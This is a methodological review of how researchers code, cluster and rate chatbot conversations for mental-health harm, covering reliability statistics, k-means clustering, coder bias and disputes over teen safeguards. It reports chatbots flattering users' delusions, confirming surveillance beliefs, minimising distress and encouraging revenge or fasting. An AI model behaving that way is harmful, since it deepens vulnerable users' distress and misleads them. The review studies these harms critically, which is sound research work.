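The "not relevant" ratings could have inflated agreement in the VERA-MH study. If a clinician saw no sign of suicide risk, the remaining four dimensions were automatically rated "not relevant", so two clinicians who agreed once could get credit for agreeing five times. Bentley and colleagues recalculated alpha without the carried-over ratings. In a second check, they excluded every case with a "not relevant" rating and used ordinal alpha. Alpha ranged from 0.76 to 0.81 across these checks, so the carried-over ratings don't explain the high agreement.

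Combining the dimensions in one alpha is a more plausible explanation. GPT-4o gave the worst rating to half of the conversations for failing to ask about risk, but to only 3% for overstepping the limits of an AI. Two coders who knew this pattern could agree more often than chance without reading carefully. The psychiatrists' alpha was 0.147 for all eight qualities together, but the eight separate alphas averaged only 0.03. Bentley and colleagues report that agreement differed between dimensions, and that clinicians disagreed 34% of the time about guidance to human care. The separate alphas are therefore a better basis for comparing the two studies than the combined 0.77.

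The choice of coders probably widened the gap between the results. Jafari and colleagues deliberately chose psychiatrists with different specialties and theoretical views. The six VERA-MH clinicians and the researchers all worked for Spring Health. Bentley and colleagues warn that shared training, culture and rules about risk may have raised agreement. The clinicians also received feedback, although alpha did not rise as the study went on.

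The model coders' results are some evidence that the clinicians' shared employer does not fully explain their agreement. Models from three developers used the form's wording without the clinicians' training, and they agreed with the clinicians' majority about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another. Much of the clinicians' shared understanding must therefore have been in the written form. Clinicians from other organisations might still interpret the form differently, and Bentley and colleagues recommend testing this.

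The form is the most plausible remaining explanation. A clinician using it mostly decides what the chatbot did, such as whether it asked directly about suicidal thoughts. The psychiatrists had to predict what a reply might do to someone they knew only from a single prompt. One explained the difficulty: "I might imagine a different person than you do." The VERA-MH clinicians had a whole conversation, so they had to imagine less about the user.

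Some of the psychiatrists' level descriptions were also ambiguous. For boundaries, a 2 meant the chatbot gave no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment plans, and a 4 meant it stated its role clearly and recommended professional care when warranted. A reply that recommends a doctor but never mentions being an AI fits half of each description. When the first psychiatrist gave a 4, the third gave a 2 in 96% of cases. Jafari and colleagues attribute this to incompatible clinical philosophies and doubt that more calibration would help. The interviews support a real difference in standards, but rating the disclaimer and the clinical advice separately would show how much of the disagreement came from the wording.

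A later version of VERA-MH, described by Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) in *VERA-MH*, goes further in this direction. A model coder answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no, in order of decreasing severity. The first "yes" sets the rating for a dimension, and the coder skips that dimension's remaining questions. A developer can see which failure caused a bad rating, but can't tell whether there were others unless the coder answers every question.

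Belli and colleagues say this question-by-question structure made both clinicians and models more consistent. They cite Bentley and colleagues, but that article gives no figures for clinicians using a different form. The claim is plausible but needs a direct comparison to support it.

Coders using a checklist can also agree because its designers decided in advance how serious each behaviour is. A chatbot that never asks a suicidal user about suicide and one that describes a method get the same rating, though on different dimensions. Researchers who want to preserve disagreement could object that the designers settled the hardest questions before the coders began. The designers did so openly, after inviting public comments for 60 days, and a developer can read the rules and challenge them. An alpha of 0.77 shows that clinicians can apply those rules consistently, but it doesn't show that they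 would have ranked the harms the same way themselves.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

An easy first step would be for the two groups to exchange their material, which both have made public. The three psychiatrists could rate the 90 VERA-MH conversations with the checklist, and the Spring Health clinicians could use the five-level scale on the 72 replies in the psychiatrists' set that concern suicide or self-harm. If the psychiatrists agreed well on the conversations, their different philosophies would not be the main obstacle to agreement. If the clinicians agreed poorly on the replies, working for the same company would not be enough to produce agreement.

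The exchange would still change the form and the material at the same time. To separate their effects, researchers could choose 120 conversations that range evenly from harmless to very harmful and recruit 36 clinicians, half from one employer and half from many. They would randomly assign a third of each group to an open scale from 1 to 10, a third to five described levels and a third to a checklist. Everyone would receive the same amount of training, then rate the same conversations alone and without feedback. At ten minutes per conversation, each clinician would need 20 hours.

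If the checklist produced the best agreement in both groups, the form would be the likely reason. If the clinicians with a shared employer agreed more on all three forms, shared practice would matter too. The researchers could then recalculate agreement for the 60 mildest conversations alone, to see how far it falls when the harms are more alike. Rating 20 conversations again a month later would show how consistent each clinician is, which Jafari and colleagues could not measure because their psychiatrists rated each reply only once.

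The three forms have different numbers of levels, which makes their coefficients hard to compare. The researchers should therefore also compare the forms on a practical decision, such as which 20 conversations most need human review. With the open scale and the described levels, each clinician's choices would be the conversations they scored as worst. The checklist has five dimensions, so the researchers would need to decide beforehand how to combine them.

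To find out whether the ratings capture severity, a separate panel should compare pairs of conversations and say which is worse. The panel should include clinicians and people who have been suicidal. It should mostly compare conversations that the checklist rates as equally bad, such as one where the chatbot never asked about suicide and one where it described a method. If the panel consistently considers one conversation in such a pair much worse, the checklist needs another level, even if its coders agree closely.

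## Whether harm clusters are found or imposed

After coding and rating conversations, researchers often use named clusters to describe the kinds of harm in them. A clustering program will divide any set of texts into as many groups as its user requests, so a list of named clusters is not evidence that harm falls into those groups.

### Three ways to form clusters

The simplest method is to group codes by meaning, as Moore's team did when it sorted its 28 codes into five categories. Readers can see the reasoning, and if they disagree, they can regroup the codes without changing the percentage for each one.

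Researchers can also group codes that tend to appear in the same conversations. Suppose a chatbot claims to be sentient in 20 of 100 conversations and declares love in 25, and 15 conversations contain both. Of the 30 conversations that contain either code, 15 contain both, an overlap of 0.50. A program can calculate this for every pair of codes and group the codes that overlap most. The groups can show which harms occur together, but codes also overlap when their definitions do, or because long conversations give every code more chances to appear.

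Researchers with too many conversations to code by hand often group them automatically. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space, with similar texts close together. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the points into k groups, a number the researchers choose. It places k centres, often at random, and assigns every point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its points, reassigns the points, and repeats this until nothing changes. Finally, a language model reads texts from each group and names the group.

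The random starting positions in k-means can change which clusters it finds. For example, among four users with delusions, one might believe that demons are following her, another that government agents are following him, a third that he is a prophet, and a fourth that she is her country's rightful president. If the points representing their texts form a square, k-means with two groups can split them into persecution and grandeur or into religion and politics. Both divisions fit equally well, so which one the researchers get depends on the starting positions. A language model could generate sensible names for either division.

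### From 1.5 million conversations to named clusters

Sharma and colleagues used embeddings and k-means in their January 2026 study of Claude. They randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, removed conversations with little risk of distortion, such as requests for computer code, and those where the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the sample.

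The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation on seven scales. Three of them measure the potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality, value judgments or actions. The other four measure "amplifying factors" that may make distortion more likely: treating the AI as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it, and the user's vulnerability. Each scale has four levels, which the study defines for value judgments in phrases like these:

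| Level | From the definition |
|---|---|
| None | "offers multiple perspectives without imposing judgment" |
| Mild | "AI may subtly influence but user maintains authority" |
| Moderate | "AI becomes arbiter of right/wrong" |
| Severe | "User systematically outsources moral judgment" |

The lowest level describes the AI's behaviour and the highest describes the user's, so either can move a conversation up the scale.

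In its own summary of the study, Anthropic gives approximate rates for every level:

| Scale | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
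| Dependence | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

The 1 in 1,300 figure for severe reality distortion corresponds to 0.076% in the paper. Moderate or severe distortion was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8% in the paper and 9.5% in Anthropic's chart.

Sharma and colleagues also rated 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 on which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe distortion potential rose over that period, and users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. They cannot tell whether the rise came from Claude, its users or a change in who gives feedback.

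Opus 4.5 first described the relevant behaviour in each conversation. The team then embedded these descriptions, ran k-means separately for each level of each scale, and had a language model summarise the clusters. These steps follow Clio, a tool Anthropic developed to study patterns of use without anyone reading individual conversations. In one severe cluster, "Personal Persecution Narrative Validation", Claude told users that coincidences and technical glitches proved they were under surveillance.

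The researchers grouped the conversations rated moderate or severe into 1,213 clusters across the seven scales. On five of the scales, the average cluster has between 54 and 57 conversations. Vulnerability has eight times as many conversations as dependence and eight times as many clusters. Most likely, the researchers chose the number of clusters, k, to produce clusters of a convenient size. If the clusters were natural kinds of harm, their number probably would not grow in proportion to the sample size.

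The rating instructions probably shaped the clusters too. The definition of severe reality distortion gives grandiose identity claims and paranoia as examples of delusions, and the two severe clusters the paper presents in most detail concern grandiose identities and persecution. The researchers developed their definitions partly by clustering summaries of earlier conversations, so the examples may well reflect what users talk about. But the model was told to look for these two themes, so the fact that it found them only weakly confirms this.

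### One person, 50 conversations

To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, for 350 ratings in total. Opus 4.5 chose the same level for 74.29% of them and came within one level for 96.29%. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a coder who always answered "mild" would be within one level on every case except the severe ones. The team still chose Opus over Claude Sonnet 4.5 because of that figure, although Sonnet had slightly more exact matches (75.71%).

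The 50 conversations were in English and came from users who had clicked thumbs up or down, which shares the text with Anthropic. The researchers included many that an earlier classifier had rated severe, so that the sample would contain enough of them.

The check is reasonable evidence that Opus broadly applied the scales as intended. It cannot show whether a second person would have given the same ratings, and it offers little support for the published rates. The paper's validation appendix explains how the team drew the sample but does not give the number of human ratings at each level, so readers can't tell how often a severe rating was correct.

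This matters because severe ratings are rare. About 1,140 conversations were rated severe for reality distortion, or 1% of those that passed the screening. A false-positive rate of 1% could therefore produce all of these ratings, and a check of 50 conversations is too small to rule that out.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, reports a similar one-person check, which is more informative because it gives separate results for each category. One researcher labelled 194 conversations without seeing the model's answers. The model found 78% of the conversations that the researcher labelled as mainly self-expression, but the researcher agreed with only 35% of the conversations the model put there. The model therefore labelled more than twice as many conversations this way as the researcher did, and the team treats the model's rate for that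 category as an upper bound.

Sharma and colleagues tested the screening separately, on 5,000 conversations with user feedback. Haiku removed 12% of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. The test compares one model with another, so it can't show how many harmful conversations both would miss.

### Fifteen failure patterns

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim for its clusters. The researchers started from 18 reported cases in which chatbot use had contributed to serious harm, such as a suicide or a violent attack. GPT-5, a language model, expanded these into 2,160 scenarios about addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide, and wrote the users' messages. Four chatbots replied, and GPT-5-mini classified each reply as improving the user's situation,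 worsening it or doing neither. It classified 51,693 replies as worsening the situation. The researchers leave a comparison with clinicians' judgments to future work.

The team clustered the harmful replies in two stages and chose the number of clusters by silhouette score, which compares each text's distance from its own cluster with its distance from the nearest other one. The score is close to 1 when clusters are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when texts lie on the border between them. The procedure produced four categories, which the team divided into 15 patterns. They used GPT-5-mini to name each pattern from 10 to 15 examples.

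| Category | Share of harmful replies | Patterns | Most common scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional minimization | 35.1% | 2 | Psychosis (38.4%) |
| Maladaptive support | 29.8% | 9 | Addiction (55.0%) |
| Aggression escalation | 22.5% | 2 | Homicide (87.1%) |
| Eating disorder enablement | 12.6% | 2 | Anorexia (94.3%) |

Three of the 15 patterns have the same name, "Minimizing Emotional Distress". Two belong to the emotional minimization category and the third to maladaptive support. Minimizing distress therefore makes up 35.1% of harmful replies if we count by category and 39.6% if we count by name.

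Two of the categories largely reproduce topics that the researchers chose for their scenarios. They embedded each reply together with the user's message, so replies to messages about food would tend to cluster together however the chatbot handled them. If the researchers had included scenarios about gambling, they might have found a gambling category. Embedding the replies alone would show how much of the division comes from the chatbots' behaviour.

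Some patterns also consist mostly of replies from one chatbot. Google's Gemma 3 produced 74% of the replies in "Promoting Aggression and Revenge", while Sao10K Euryale, a model popular for role-play, produced 60% of those in "Normalizing Aggressive Behavior". The program may have separated two ways of encouraging violence, or just the two models' writing styles.

Another cluster, "Inadequate Crisis Response", contains 810 replies, nearly all from Meta's Llama 4, which repeatedly answered, "I can't help with that." But when a user described shoving her father into a table, GPT-5-mini rated the same answer from Llama as neutral. The size of the cluster therefore depends on earlier, apparently inconsistent ratings of whether a refusal makes things worse.

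Archiwaranguprok and colleagues defend their clusters with a two-dimensional map of all the harmful replies, coloured by pattern. They write that its structure "confirms that harm patterns are semantically distinct rather than artifacts of clustering methodology". But the map uses the same embeddings as k-means, which groups nearby points, so points of the same colour would tend to lie together even if there were no gaps between the clusters.

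The silhouette score can't show whether clusters are found or imposed either. Researchers can calculate it only for two or more clusters, so it can never show that there are none. When the team used the same method on its 2,160 scenarios, the best score for the initial division was just 0.273. One final cluster of 370 scenarios was mainly about anorexia, a topic for which the team had generated 360. The team split the larger of the two initial groups into ten clusters, the most it tried, so a wider search might have produced more.

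### Testing a clustering

Researchers can test a clustering by repeating it with different settings and checking which clusters reappear. They can change the number of clusters, the embedding model, and the seed that sets the random starting positions. If a language model wrote the descriptions, they can also have it write new ones.

The adjusted Rand index measures how similar two clusterings are by looking at pairs of items. Suppose one run puts conversations A, B and C in one cluster and D, E and F in another. A second run moves C into the cluster with D, E and F. The six conversations form 15 pairs. The first run puts six pairs together and the second puts seven together, but only four pairs are together in both. If conversations had landed at random in clusters of these sizes, the expected overlap would be 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8 pairs. The average of six and seven is 6.5, so the index is:

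(4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32

As with kappa, an index of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. For the four users with delusions, comparing the two possible divisions gives an index of −0.5.

The index can stay high even when a small cluster disappears. Suppose a program sorts 1,000 conversations into two clusters of 490 and one of 20, and the smallest contains all the conversations about suicide. If a second run divides those 20 equally between the large clusters, the index is still 0.96. Researchers should therefore also report how much of each cluster stays together across runs.

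A clustering can also be stable when the data have no separate groups. If conversations range smoothly from slight flattery to complete agreement with a delusion, k-means with two clusters will split the range near the middle every time. Researchers can test for this by generating artificial data with the same spread but no clusters, then checking whether the real data have a clearly higher silhouette score.

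Testing the names requires two people who have not seen the results. Each reads the cluster names and descriptions, then sorts a shuffled set of items into the clusters or into "none of these". If the two mostly agree with each other and with the program, the names describe the clusters well. Nobody could reliably pass this test on the 15 failure patterns using the names alone, because three of the names are identical. Two of the severe clusters in the Claude study would also be hard to tell apart. One contains users who believe they are prophets or divine beings, and the other contains users who believe they are cosmic warriors or divine incarnations, so a user who claimed to be a god could fit either.

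In describing its clustering method, neither team reports a rerun with other seeds or embeddings, an adjusted Rand index or a blind sorting test. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues compared different numbers of clusters to choose one, not to see which patterns survived. Sharma and colleagues noticed during development that the cluster summaries did not always match the conversations. Privacy rules limit what people can read in ordinary Claude conversations, but the team could have run a sorting test on conversations that users had shared through feedback. Those limits do not apply to the simulated conversations.

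### One severity level for a whole cluster

Clusters can mix conversations of different severity, so researchers need a rule before they call a whole cluster severe. Suppose a cluster has 35 mild conversations, 10 moderate ones and 5 severe ones. It would be rated mild by its most common level but severe by its worst. If a report labels the cluster "severe" and gives its size as 50, readers will overestimate the number of severe conversations tenfold.

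Sharma and colleagues avoided this by rating the conversations first and then clustering each severity level separately, so every conversation in a severe cluster was itself rated severe. But this method can split one pattern of behaviour between two levels. For example, users who call Claude their guru appear in both a moderate cluster and a severe one.

This rule also carries rating errors into the clusters. Because severe is the top level, any mistaken rating in a severe cluster is too high. Moderate ratings for reality distortion outnumber severe ones by about five to one. If Opus had rated 5% of the truly moderate conversations one level too high, those conversations would make up more than a quarter of the severe group.

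Archiwaranguprok and colleagues did not rate the severity of the harmful replies. Praise for skipping a meal, encouragement to take revenge and "I can't help with that" each count as one reply that made things worse. The researchers report how far the user's crisis had progressed in each cluster, but not how much damage the replies could do.

The safest practice is to publish the number of conversations at each severity level in every cluster. Readers could then see that the invented cluster was 70% mild, 20% moderate and 10% severe, and decide whether it deserves urgent attention.

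### Finding cases or counting kinds

Researchers who use clusters to find cases can reply that a cluster doesn't have to be a natural kind to be useful. It can lead them to a problem even if it would disappear with another seed. Clusters helped Sharma and colleagues find mistakes in their own ratings. Among the conversations that Opus had flagged for treating Claude as a superior, they found some in which users did the opposite and made Claude call them "Master". Another cluster, rated as moderate vulnerability, consisted of role-play about abuse and suicide, in which it was mostly unclear whether the users were in distress themselves.

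However, both teams also used their clusters to count. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues publish the size of every pattern and call the patterns "actionable targets" for developers. A developer who reads that 35.1% of harmful replies minimize distress might work on that problem first, although the figure could change with another embedding model or number of clusters.

Sharma and colleagues estimated how often each mechanism of reality distortion occurred by having Opus code the descriptions of 132 clusters and weighting the results by cluster size. They report that "sycophantic validation", in which Claude flatters users by endorsing their beliefs, was the most common mechanism and that outright fabrication was rare. But each description covers about 55 conversations. If a description mentions flattery, all 55 count, even if only 30 contain it. Fabrication could occur in three conversations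 in every cluster and still be estimated at zero if no description mentioned it. The rating instructions also list sycophantic validation as a sign of moderate distortion, which partly accounts for its high rank.

The study's main rates do not depend on the clustering. The 0.076%, for example, comes from ratings of individual conversations. Sharma and colleagues do warn readers not to treat their results as precise estimates.

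The objection to counting is therefore right about percentages that depend on where a program draws cluster borders, but researchers can still use clusters to search. They can draft a code from a cluster and then count with the code. For example, the Claude study has clusters of users who repeatedly ask for the same reassurance, under both dependence and attachment. A team could write one definition of compulsive reassurance-seeking, with exclusions and examples, and have people apply it to a random sample that includes conversations the screening removed. The resulting percentage would not depend on the seed, the embedding model or the number of clusters.

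## Whether coders' prior views tilt the codes, and which safeguards work

An agreement score can't reveal a bias that all the coders share. If five people who distrust companion apps all read "I missed you today" as manipulation, they will agree with one another but may report far too much manipulation. Prior views can also affect which logs researchers collect and how they settle disagreements.

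### Coders' attitudes

Most of the evidence on attitudes comes from social media posts, not chat logs. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 people in the United States rate 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five contained swear words and five were in African American English. The participants then answered questionnaires about their beliefs.

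People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated the prejudiced posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. Scores on that scale account for about a third of the variation in people's average ratings. People who believed more strongly that hate speech does harm rated the posts as more racist (0.53). The coders' race mattered less. Black participants gave the prejudiced posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and White participants gave them 3.59.

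The team's second study was more like an ordinary coding project: 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. The links ran in the same direction, but the coefficients were only −0.19 and 0.15. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable because in the first study the researchers averaged each person's ratings over several posts, which removes much of the noise, and measured beliefs with full questionnaires instead of single questions. The second study is the better guide to how much one coder's beliefs would affect a single code on a single message.

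Sap and colleagues wanted personal opinions, so they left "racist" and "offensive" undefined. A codebook with exclusions and examples should reduce the influence of coders' beliefs but can't eliminate it. For instance, the code for grand significance excludes ordinary encouragement, but each coder still has to decide which encouragement is ordinary.

Later researchers have disagreed about how much a coder's background matters. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed four datasets of harmful language. For two of them, they report full-data results from a model that gives each coder a personal baseline. The baseline keeps one habitually strict coder from counting as evidence about everyone of the same age or politics. No general characteristic of the coders had a clear effect by itself in either dataset.

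An earlier analysis of one of these datasets had found such effects, and Maurer and colleagues think the missing baselines may be the reason. In that dataset, 262 people supplied 13,036 ratings, or about 50 each. If researchers treat the ratings as independent, then the 500 or so ratings from ten strict coders who happen to be over 60 count as separate pieces of evidence that older people are strict.

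The result doesn't show that coders are unbiased. The statistical method pushes small effects towards zero, so it could miss weak ones. Across the four datasets, Maurer and colleagues still report that coders' attitudes play a strong role. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) also links polarised ratings to coders' gender and, in all but one dataset, to their ethnicity. On some measures, including opinions about toxicity, the split widened as the groups' positions moved further apart.

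For chat logs, the attitudes most likely to affect the codes are those about the subject itself, such as whether loving a chatbot is unhealthy. A team could ask its coders about these attitudes before they start and publish the answers with the codes. Nobody appears to have tested whether such attitudes predict codes for dependence or delusion.

### What coders have been told to expect

A coder who knows that a reply came from a notorious companion app may read it less charitably than the same words from a respected assistant. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested a similar effect on users. They showed each of 162 people a page describing a language model's release date and abilities, then gave them one of six models to work with. A third of the participants saw an accurate description of their model, a third saw a description of a better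 model, and a third saw a description of a worse one.

Before using the model, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.79 among those who had read the unflattering one, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. The gap on a scale of usefulness and ease of use was 0.43 standard deviations. These first ratings mostly show that people believed what they had read. The gap narrowed but did not close after three tasks with the model, which is the result that matters for coding.

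The descriptions did not affect the quality of people's work, which depended on the model they were actually using. Whether the model had met their expectations predicted how their impressions changed, but the quality of their work did not.

These participants gave overall impressions of a tool they had used themselves, whereas coders apply written definitions to other people's conversations. The effect on coders is probably smaller for a code like "recommends a crisis line" than for an open scale from "safe" to "harmful", because coders can check whether a phone number is there.

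### Knowing how the story ended

Some of the most important logs belong to people who died, and a coder who knows this may see a warning in a message that would otherwise have seemed unremarkable. Suppose a man writes, "I'm tired of everything today", and the chatbot replies, "Then rest. You've done enough." A coder who knows that the man killed himself that night may read the reply as encouragement, though it would look like sympathy if the man had gone to work the next morning.

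Medical reviewers show this hindsight effect. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases that had ended in injury. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points.

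Like the anaesthetist's care, the chatbot's reply was given before anyone could have known the outcome. But there is a reasonable argument for telling coders the outcome, because the man's death is evidence about his state of mind that evening. A coder who ignores it may wrongly record that he showed no risk.

Researchers can reduce hindsight bias by having separate groups code the user and the chatbot. Coders who know the outcome can code the user's state, while coders who don't can judge whether the chatbot responded well to what was on the screen. Hindsight will still affect the codebook if researchers wrote the codes after reading the fatal logs, because they will have included whatever stood out in them.

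### Logs chosen because someone was hurt

All 19 users in the study by Moore and colleagues had reported psychological harm. Researchers can use their logs to see what happened to them, but not to tell which chatbot behaviors were more common with them than with people who came to no harm. If a chatbot claims to be sentient in nearly every harmed user's log, it may do the same with nearly every other heavy user.

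To find out, researchers need comparison logs from people who used similar chatbots and were not hurt. Suppose a pattern appears in 80 of 100 harmed users' logs and 40 of 100 comparison logs. The odds of finding it are six times as high among the harmed users, which would be a strong lead. But most users whose logs contain the pattern could still be unharmed. If one user in 10,000 is harmed overall, these figures imply harm to about one in 5,000 users whose logs contain it.

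The choice of comparison logs can create or hide a difference. People who reported harm often wrote thousands of messages, and a short log is less likely to contain any given behavior. Researchers could therefore choose comparison users who wrote about as much. But if declarations of love kept the harmed users talking, matching on length would hide part of the effect. Reporting the comparison both with and without matching is safest.

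People who donate chats for the comparison group also select themselves. Someone who wants to show that companion apps are harmless may have deleted the worst parts of their chat history before sharing it. This would be easier to detect if researchers asked both groups for complete exports and asked what they had removed.

### Coders with a stake

Companies have a commercial reason to find their own chatbots safe, and campaigners need findings that justify their campaigns. These interests can be hard to separate from ordinary disagreement about method, as in the dispute over ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17 that OpenAI launched on August 18, 2026.

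On October 7, the advocacy group Common Sense Media rated the product an "unacceptable risk". The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes the tests, in which the group's staff ran more than 4,000 prompts on test accounts, using the same prompts before and after the launch. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to make more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the testers considered warranted, and it scored below the institute's 95% threshold on three of five severe harms. Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual role-play.

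The testers also opened more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account and explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating in them. No parent account received an alert. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered alerts, so the institute suggests that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is.

OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. The company says that linking a parent's account to a teenager's can take several hours (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). In a statement published by Marketplace (*ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026), OpenAI adds that in that case the tests would not establish whether alerts work as designed.

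Both explanations fit the alerts, because an account with weeks of history had probably also had longer to finish linking. The two sides could settle the matter by linking new accounts, waiting until OpenAI confirms that the controls are active, and then sending the same messages. If the alerts still didn't arrive, OpenAI's explanation would be wrong. Either way, a parent might reasonably object to a silent delay of several hours.

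OpenAI's objection about linking doesn't apply to the missed referrals. On those, the company says its larger-scale data show that more hotline information reached users under 18 during the period studied. This measures referrals given, not the missed referrals the institute complained about. Both claims could be true if more teenagers in distress were using ChatGPT, or if it gave hotline numbers in more conversations that didn't need them.

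The Youth AI Safety Institute's figure depends on which conversations its testers decided warranted a referral, and a stricter tester would find more failures in the same replies. Comparing results from before and after the launch reduces this problem if the testers applied the same standard throughout, but they knew which version they were testing. The institute also describes its assessments as adversarial stress tests, so its percentages don't estimate how often ordinary teenagers meet these failures.

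Part of the dispute is over what should count as a failure, which more accurate coders would not resolve. Teenagers can leave the study mode during hours their parents have set for it. The institute counts this as a failure, while OpenAI says it made the arrangement flexible on purpose. The institute also counted it as a failure when a user repeatedly claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT didn't switch to the teen version. OpenAI says it deliberately relies on several signals and may take two weeks.

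It is also hard to say which result each side's interests favor. Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The institute discloses its industry funding and says it has full editorial independence. A harsh rating of a funder is some evidence of that independence, but it doesn't show that the testers coded accurately.

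### Seeing the model's answer first

Coders who see a model's label before choosing their own tend to follow it, an effect called anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested this on subjective coding tasks with 410 people in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025). People who saw a language model's suggestions often adopted them, which changed the overall distribution of labels. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster. Models also appeared more accurate when scored against these labels than against labels people had chosen without help.

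Anchoring does the most damage when the model is wrong. Park, Ellezhuthil and colleagues, in *Collaborative human-AI risk annotation*, describe an experiment by Xinru Wang and colleagues (2024) on tasks that included hate speech. When the model made mistakes on complex or specialised material, people who worked without its help were the most accurate.

Showing coders the model's label can make their codes more accurate and still ruin the check on the model. Suppose a model applies a yes-or-no code correctly to 90% of messages. A person working alone is right on 80%, but this rises to 90% when the person sees a correct label and falls to 60% when the label is wrong. Seeing the labels therefore raises the person's overall accuracy from 80% to 87%. But it also raises the person's agreement with the model from 74% to 85%, although the model's accuracy hasn't changed.

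Coders can therefore look at a model's answers if they are correcting its codes for use. If they are measuring how good the model is, they have to code the conversations before seeing its answers, as the human judges in Moore's study did.

### Thirteen disputed outputs

Even coders who begin without seeing an automatic classifier's verdicts can be drawn towards them during adjudication. Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, describe how this happened to them. They had written a text-matching classifier to decide whether a language model's output contains an attempt to use a software tool. To check it, a person coded 98 outputs without seeing its verdicts, and the kappa between the two sets of codes was 0.713.

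The person and the classifier disagreed on 13 outputs. When the researchers showed the person the disputed passages again, the person changed ten decisions to match the classifier's, which raised kappa to 0.936.

The agreement score was almost bound to rise, because the researchers looked again only at outputs where the two had disagreed, so every change of mind turned a disagreement into an agreement. Nobody reread the 85 outputs on which the two had agreed, where a change of mind would have lowered the score. The table also shows the average result if the person had settled the 13 disputes by tossing a coin.

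| | Both "yes" | Only classifier | Only person | Both "no" | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coding | 28 | 12 | 1 | 57 | 0.713 |
| After the second look | 38 | 2 | 1 | 57 | 0.936 |
| Coin toss on the 13 | 34 | 6 | 0.5 | 57.5 | 0.86 |

Random answers would have produced about two-thirds of the improvement. The researchers also showed the person only the passage that the classifier had matched, which directed the person to the evidence for the classifier's answer.

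The reversals may still have been correct. In 11 of the 12 cases that only the classifier had marked, the attempt came after a block of computer code, and the person had apparently stopped reading too soon. In the twelfth, the coding sheet had cut off the relevant text. But the new kappa can't show that the reversals were correct, because it would have risen in the same way if the person had given in.

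Wang and Sang noticed the problem and started again with a second person, who coded the same outputs in full without seeing any earlier labels. They also decided in advance that a third person, who saw nobody's answers, would decide every output on which the two people and the classifier did not all agree. There were 15 of these, and the third person decided against the classifier on six. Kappa between the classifier and the final labels was 0.871. People upheld 95% of the classifier's labels in its main category in the first adjudication and 90% in the second.

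That procedure is much fairer, but it leaves 83 unanimous outputs unchecked, and all three could have made the same mistake on some of them. Also sending the third person a random sample of the unanimous outputs, mixed in with the disputed ones, would show how often that happens.

Teams that code chat logs face the same temptation when they review a model coder's apparent errors. If they reread only the messages on which people and the model disagree, they will find and fix some human mistakes, and the model's score will improve. They should publish the score from before the review, as Nguyen and colleagues did for agreement among their human coders.

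### Hiding the model, the outcome and the hypothesis

The obvious defence against expectation and hindsight is to withhold from coders the information that produces them. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* comes close to this. Its 27 clinicians rated chatbot replies without knowing which model had written each reply, which vulnerability or intention the simulated user had, or how the automatic judge had scored the reply.

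No clinicians rated the replies with that information, so the study can't show how much difference hiding it made. The experiments on expectation and hindsight are better evidence, because they show that people given different descriptions of the same thing judge it differently. Removing the description should remove that source of difference. But all of Caplan's reviewers knew that the patient had been injured, and nobody appears to have tested whether coders of chat logs judge the same conversation differently when they know its outcome.

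Hiding information from coders is a problem when they need it to judge harm. A reply that praises a week of fasting may be harmless to one user and dangerous to another with anorexia. If researchers hide the diagnosis, the clinicians coding the reply can judge only what the message reveals. Hiding it is appropriate when the chatbot had no access to the diagnosis either, but would be misleading if the user had mentioned the illness an hour earlier.

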